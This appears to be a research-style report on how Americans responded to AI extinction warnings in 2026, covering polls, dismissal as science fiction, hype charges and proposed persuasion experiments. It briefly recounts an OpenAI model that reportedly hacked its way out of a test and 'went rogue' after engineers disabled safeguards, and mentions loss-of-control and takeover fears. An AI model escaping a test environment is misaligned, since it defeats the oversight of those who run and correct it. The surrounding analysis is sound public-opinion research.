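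The evidence is best for the first. Jain's figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. Since 6% ranked AI in their top two, roughly two thirds of the people who prioritised it did not think extinction was likely. They were presumably more concerned about issues like jobs and electricity prices. Jain's poll came before the September warnings, and repeating it would be one of the cheapest ways to find out whether they made extinction a priority for anyone.

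How much voters care about an issue can change suddenly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where it was hard to tell from polls how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a priority only after a crisis. If so, the low level of political action in the autumn of 2026 is a poor guide to how people would behave after a visible disaster, though by then it might be too late for the measures that the warnings were meant to promote.

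Helplessness may keep worried people from acting, but nobody has measured it properly. The Fox News question on confidence in the government comes closest, but it covers only one of the beliefs that make up confidence in a political remedy. A pollster would have to measure the others too, then ask the same people months later whether they had taken any political action. If people who felt hopeless had done less than equally worried people who felt hopeful, helplessness would be a plausible cause.

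The lack of opportunities to act deserves more attention. A voter who wanted to use the November election to punish the party that was worse on AI would first have had to work out which party that was. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Sanders and Casar's bill gave people something to support, but most would have had to hear of it, find their representative's address and write without being asked. In Goldwert and colleagues' climate study, where the researchers asked for a letter and delivered it, 41% of the control group wrote one. An experimenter could make the same offer to people worried about extinction. If many accepted, that would suggest people had been silent more for lack of opportunity than out of despair.

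Data centres are the easiest part of the AI industry for people to oppose, because a council or a state can refuse to allow one. They featured prominently in major races before the midterms, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Some of that opposition could come from fear of AI itself, but when Quinnipiac asked opponents about their reasons in March, it didn't offer the danger of AI as one. Of the reasons it did offer, 72% said electricity costs were part of why they were opposed, 64% said water use was, and 41% said noise was.

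## Dismissal as science fiction and suspicion of industry hype

Most Americans in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Some of them may have considered the arguments and found them weak. Others may think the story sounds like a film, or that the person telling it has something to gain. A campaigner could answer the first of these two objections by explaining more clearly how AI might kill people, but that won't reassure people who suspect the speaker's motives and might listen only to someone else.

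### How often people think of films

There is very little evidence on how many people dismiss the danger as science fiction. Rethink Priorities came closest when it examined why some Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the most common theme was that other problems mattered more. None of the September polls described here asked people who saw little risk whether films had influenced their view. The remaining evidence is mostly public statements, where people with almost any opinion about AI mention science fiction.

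Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, cited "The Terminator risk" to explain why he takes AI seriously. According to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), he meant that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer works for us. Ortutay and Sanders write that loss of control was "once the stuff of science fiction" but has become a more pressing concern. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026), an article on a conservative blog, quotes someone warning that the technology is "basically out of science fiction".

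Other people do use fiction to dismiss the danger. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that President Trump assured a conference of technology executives that "the robots will not be taking over". Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a magazine essay about Eliezer Yudkowsky, is subtitled "AI doomerism as fan fiction". But House Speaker Mike Johnson was referring to a media panic shortly before an election when he defended Trump by saying "We've all seen this movie before". A researcher who searched politicians' remarks for film references would probably mistake this for a comparison to science fiction, and might misread Kennedy too.

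A film could plausibly make AI risk seem either more or less believable. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture machines turning on people, and people tend to think an event more likely when they can picture it easily. But they also know that a screenwriter made it up. The film may also give them the wrong picture of the risk. Trump denied that robots would take over, whereas Hubinger's warning was about AI that its makers can't control, which could do enormous damage without robots.

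*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found that pictures of menacing film AIs made no difference to people's opinions, but we can infer little from this about readers who think of *The Terminator* without prompting. Engagious acknowledged the Hollywood comparison, but changed too many other things at the same time to isolate the effect of that acknowledgment. An experimenter could easily test it by adding one sentence, such as "This may sound like *The Terminator*", to half the copies of a warning and asking readers how likely they think the danger is.

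Some people find warnings about AI unrealistic because they doubt that a model can have goals of its own. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a language model no more has such goals than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that a model has a goal because this predicts its behaviour well. In his view, people who warn of extinction then treat this description as a real cause that could generate further goals, such as gaining control of resources. The usual reply is that a system can be dangerous without any inner life, just as a chess program can take a player's queen without wanting to win. Whether a model could develop aims that nobody gave it is a harder question, and a warning that doesn't address it is unlikely to persuade a reader like Seymour.

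When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI model that had hacked its way out of a test. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had, and that Hubinger's figure of 10% had no basis. Both objections concern *message credibility*, or how believable the audience finds a text. Low credibility was also a weakness of Roniger's fear article.

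### Where the charge of hype comes from

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He mainly meant critics outside the companies who believe a company's boasts about its technology and then warn the public about that technology.

The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors". Doctorow is referring to the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta is controlling our minds repeats that sales pitch. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites a similar argument by Joseph Bernstein about disinformation. People who blamed Brexit on targeted Facebook messages were, in effect,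 telling advertisers that Facebook works.

By 2026 people were also using "criti-hype" for warnings from inside AI companies. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, describes it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. Jones thinks executives have a motive to exaggerate, whereas Vinsel thought critics were gullible. Pointing to scientists with nothing to sell is a good answer to Jones, but not to Vinsel, because an independent scientist can also believe exaggerated claims. Answering Vinsel requires evidence that AI is as capable as the warnings assume, or soon will be.

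Jones says there is no evidence that AI can improve itself in an accelerating cycle, the development many people who warn about AI fear most. But Axios reports "breathtaking leaps" over the past year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and ability to speed up AI research.

Complaints about hype usually combine three charges that can each be true without the others: that warnings advertise AI, that they help large companies get rules that shut out rivals, and that they distract from harms AI is already causing.

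### Warnings as advertising

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of AI catastrophe work as advertising. If AI can wipe out civilisation, Serazio writes, it "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". In Serazio's account, the companies need AI to seem extraordinarily powerful because investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into it and will profit only if people use it in almost every part of their lives.

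The timing of the September warnings encouraged this suspicion. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned public sale of Anthropic shares that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had already made the marketing charge against Anthropic in May 2026. Techdirt quotes an earlier argument by the journalist Brian Merchant that companies selling "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring off customers.

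AI companies may have reason to worry that alarming messages put off consumers. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), portraying AI as dangerous helps a few companies raise money by suggesting that only they can build it safely, but it is "a scary pitch to consumers". In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26% viewed AI positively. The companies' television advertising is also very different from an extinction warning. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In some, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter.

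Many large technology firms have played down the danger. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology. All four companies make money from AI, so predicting extinction is not the obvious way to sell it. A defender of the hype charge could reply that firms have different incentives. Nvidia earns more the faster everyone builds, while Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer and may gain more from talk of danger.

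The public statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fit either view. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI was famous, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. If alarm were simply good for business, he would have had no reason to drop it. But a cynic can say that alarm helped him raise his first money and reassurance later helped him avoid regulation, a theory that is very hard to test because it explains both.

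Some people who give these warnings have much less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who used to work at Google, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Paul Christiano is harder to classify because he had just joined OpenAI's board when he warned, that same week, that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence without better safety methods. Being independent also doesn't make someone an authority, and Ball points out that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists.

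The critics mostly don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour and Ball both accept that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be. This charge is more plausible than a conspiracy, and showing that the speaker is sincere doesn't refute it. But it assumes that extinction warnings bring in customers or investors, and none of these critics measures whether they do. Hoes and Gilardi's unreported data on how powerful AI seems to readers would be a first step toward testing that assumption.

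### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had asked Elon Musk about killer robots, which Soares took as a sign of interest. By September, however, Cruz was suspicious. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), he says the warnings looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that the companies wanted to profit from government rules rather than from better products. Senator Rick Scott recalled that when he was governor of Florida, businesses often asked him to regulate them because they wanted less competition.

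Regulation can work this way because some of its costs are the same for every company. If required safety tests cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up that earns $50 million. Legislators can avoid the problem by applying the law only to the largest developers.

Senator Ted Budd came closer to the advertising charge when he asked whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". They linked the alarm to the election and to growing competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

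Cruz thinks the rules would help the largest companies, whereas Trump thinks they would hurt them. According to Basu, Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies, and called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy.

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may also want a slowdown for financial reasons, because they spend money so quickly. If every leading company slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind the others.

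The companies' behaviour fits the charge only partly. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on AI developers, which is odd if they wanted regulation to protect them. They might still welcome weaker rules that they helped to write. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies' most ambitious work, though it might also preserve their lead over rivals. Even if Cruz is entirely right about what the companies want, AI could still kill everyone. His suspicion is a better reason to examine how a law treats small companies than to reject regulation altogether.

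Scott also said that people with families shouldn't build something that is going to kill their families. According to Seymour, people in the industry answer that if conscientious developers don't build AI, worse ones will. That answer makes their conduct consistent, but it is unlikely to reassure Scott, because a company that just wanted to carry on would say the same thing.

### Warnings as a distraction

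Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of an AI apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. It favors urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright instead. It cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks talk of extinction may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not.

For the general public, the best evidence is against the charge that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, doomsday headlines did not consistently reduce concern about those harms. Congress doesn't seem to have been distracted either. In the week after Amodei's essay, the House of Representatives passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centres, a present harm, and then adjourned without acting on extinction risk. One bill is weak evidence, though, since its sponsors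 had presumably been working on it before Coxon resigned.

Researchers may be easier to distract than voters. In 2024 Vinsel complained that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often then study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, rather than technology that is hurting people now. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from the American education policy centre NEPC, summarises his argument. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether he is right, because they measured what readers worry about, not what researchers choose to study.

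Warnings may also distract people from who is to blame. News outlets widely reported that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue". But Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People who read about a rogue machine may fear AI rather than want to hold OpenAI liable for its engineers' carelessness. Campaigners can easily mention the engineers' mistakes as well as the model's behaviour, because such mistakes with today's models are a good reason to worry about stronger ones.

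In *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and makes those who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. Extinction warnings could add to this problem if readers conclude that anything so dangerous must also be very reliable. However, Marcetic's complaint applies at least as much to optimistic claims about AI.

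Some left-wing writers don't accept the distraction charge and see the extinction warning as one more reason to restrain AI companies. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely treats both mass job losses and security dangers as existential risks, and thinks managing them means taking on the AI industry's concentrated power. In The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

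### What a suspicious listener should conclude

Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears a warning from a chief executive. She believes he would be 80% likely to give it if the danger were real and 60% likely if it weren't, because the warning is good for business either way. She should multiply her odds by the ratio of these two figures:

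1/9 × 0.8/0.6 ≈ 0.15

which is a probability of about 13%. Next, suppose that she hears the same warning from a researcher who has resigned instead. She thinks such a resignation is unlikely in any case, but five times as likely if the danger is real. Then

1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56

which is a probability of about 36%. Both warnings should increase her worry, but the chief executive's should barely matter. She should become less worried only if she thinks companies are more likely to give warnings when there is no danger.

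Suspicion of hype is a good reason to ignore a warning but rarely a good reason to shift one's views in the opposite direction. If people reasoned this way, warnings they suspected of hype would have no effect rather than backfire. But people who feel manipulated may resent the pressure and reject the proposed law along with the warning, as the theory of psychological reactance predicts.

Jones is more worried that repeated warnings will wear out their audience. Serazio notes that AI researchers and executives used very similar language in an open letter in March 2023. Since then, no catastrophe of that kind has happened. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the risk were 10% over ten years, spread evenly, the chance of getting through three and a half years safely would be

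0.9^0.35 ≈ 0.96

so a quiet period is almost as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong. Still, someone who remembers only that nothing happened may trust the next warning less. Jones himself takes seriously the risk that a rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and thinks exaggerated predictions make it harder to convince people of this.

### How common the suspicion is

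Landymore reports that 26% of Americans in the POLITICO poll said AI leaders were warning about the danger as a marketing stunt, and calls this group a "loud minority". In a Quinnipiac poll two weeks later, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found similarly low trust in businesses in general, with 27% trusting them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

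The 26% and 74% can both be right because the pollsters asked about different things. A person who distrusts a chief executive may think he is greedy, careless or too powerful without thinking his warning is fake. A warning about one's own product can be especially believable. Drivers don't trust a car manufacturer more because it sold them a car with faulty brakes, but few would assume it was boasting if it admitted the fault.

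In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% distrust the leaders and 73% are concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must be both distrustful and concerned (74 + 73 − 100). If the POLITICO figure of 26% also held for Quinnipiac's respondents, at least 48% of Americans would distrust the leaders without calling their warnings a stunt (74 − 26).

However, the 26% may understate how many people are suspicious. Some of the other 74% may have been unsure rather than convinced that the warnings were sincere. Someone who thinks, like Serazio, that a warning is both honest and useful for selling shares might not call it a stunt. Because the question was about marketing, it could also have missed people who suspect the companies of wanting to shut out rivals. To find out how common each suspicion is, a pollster would have to ask about each separately and let people agree with several.

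### Whether suspicion lowers support for regulation

Most Americans who distrust AI leaders still support regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards. Since 74% distrust AI leaders, at least 60% must both distrust them and support the standards (74 + 86 − 100), which is at least four in five of those who distrust them.

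These totals don't show whether distrust raises or lowers support. Support for the standards could be anywhere from 81% to 100% among people who distrust AI leaders, and from about 42% to 100% among the 24% who trust them. Quinnipiac could find out by comparing the two groups' answers.

Commentators and politicians who distrust the industry reach very different conclusions about policy. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, another left-wing magazine, cites distrust of the companies as a reason not to let them build such AI at all.

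| Who | What they suspect | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | A conspiracy to sabotage America and his legacy | No guardrails except a strong, smart president |
| Ted Budd | Companies creating demand for security products | No slowdown, but more engineering work on safety |
| Wimbish and Dayen | Companies that are burning through money | Use of existing laws |
| Jones | Self-promotion, and rules that hinder rivals | Guardrails, and more openness from the companies |
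| Current Affairs | Ruthless companies with too much power | No product that could wipe out humanity |

Support for regulation seems to depend more on whom people suspect and what they already thought of regulation than on whether they are suspicious. Someone who thinks the companies are hiding something has a reason to want inspectors, but she also has a reason to oppose the law if she thinks the companies wrote it.

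Landymore's article doesn't split the answers about marketing by party, so its party figures are only indirect evidence on suspicion of hype. In the same poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Support for a pause differed more, at 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. Trump voters might be more suspicious of the companies' motives, more worried about losing to China, or less keen on government intervention. But the gap on a pause is only four points wider than the gap on risk, and that difference could easily be chance.

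Trump's attacks on the warnings tested whether a party leader can turn his own voters against them. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, began the day after he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. It reports that 73% of Republicans prioritised safety in AI and 18% innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of how he was handling AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. There was no earlier survey to compare with, two days may be too short for partisan loyalty to take effect, and "safety" is a word few people oppose.

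Three weeks later, voters still did not share Trump's view. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly and wanted the government to write new regulations. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Many Republican politicians also distanced themselves from Trump. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, and Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. Yet *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that neither party was willing to use the public's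 mistrust of AI companies before the midterms.

Suspicion may therefore do more damage in Congress than among voters. One suspicious voter makes no difference to a bill, but Cruz chairs a committee that handles technology legislation and can make it much harder for a bill to reach a vote. This complicates the view that blunt warnings work best on politicians, which may hold for warnings from campaigners with nothing to sell but not for warnings from people who run AI companies.

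### Testing the speaker's motive

No experiment described here has varied whether the person giving an AI warning stands to profit from it. Brodeur and colleagues attributed some of their texts about AI and the environment to journalists, and one health experiment compared more and less credible sources, but neither tested the effect of a financial interest on its own. Engagious found that warnings by AI executives did not move conservatives, but it did not test the same warnings from other people, so its finding does not show whether the warnings failed because they came from executives.

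In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give people the same extinction warning from a chief executive who is about to sell shares, a researcher who has resigned and given up her shares, or a university scientist with no stake in any AI company. A control group would read nothing. The study would need about 1,570 people in each of the four groups, or 6,280 altogether, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two.

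The researchers should also vary what the speaker asks for. Half of the warnings could call for a law that applies to every developer, and half for one that exempts small companies and costs the speaker's company the most. If Cruz's suspicion is widespread, the chief executive should be much more persuasive when he asks for the law that hurts his company. The researchers would then ask participants how likely the danger is, why the speaker gave the warning, and whether they support each law.

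If the chief executive's warning backfired, readers' answers about his motives would suggest whether suspicion was the reason. If it still persuaded people, but less than the scientist's version did, campaigners would do better to quote the scientist.
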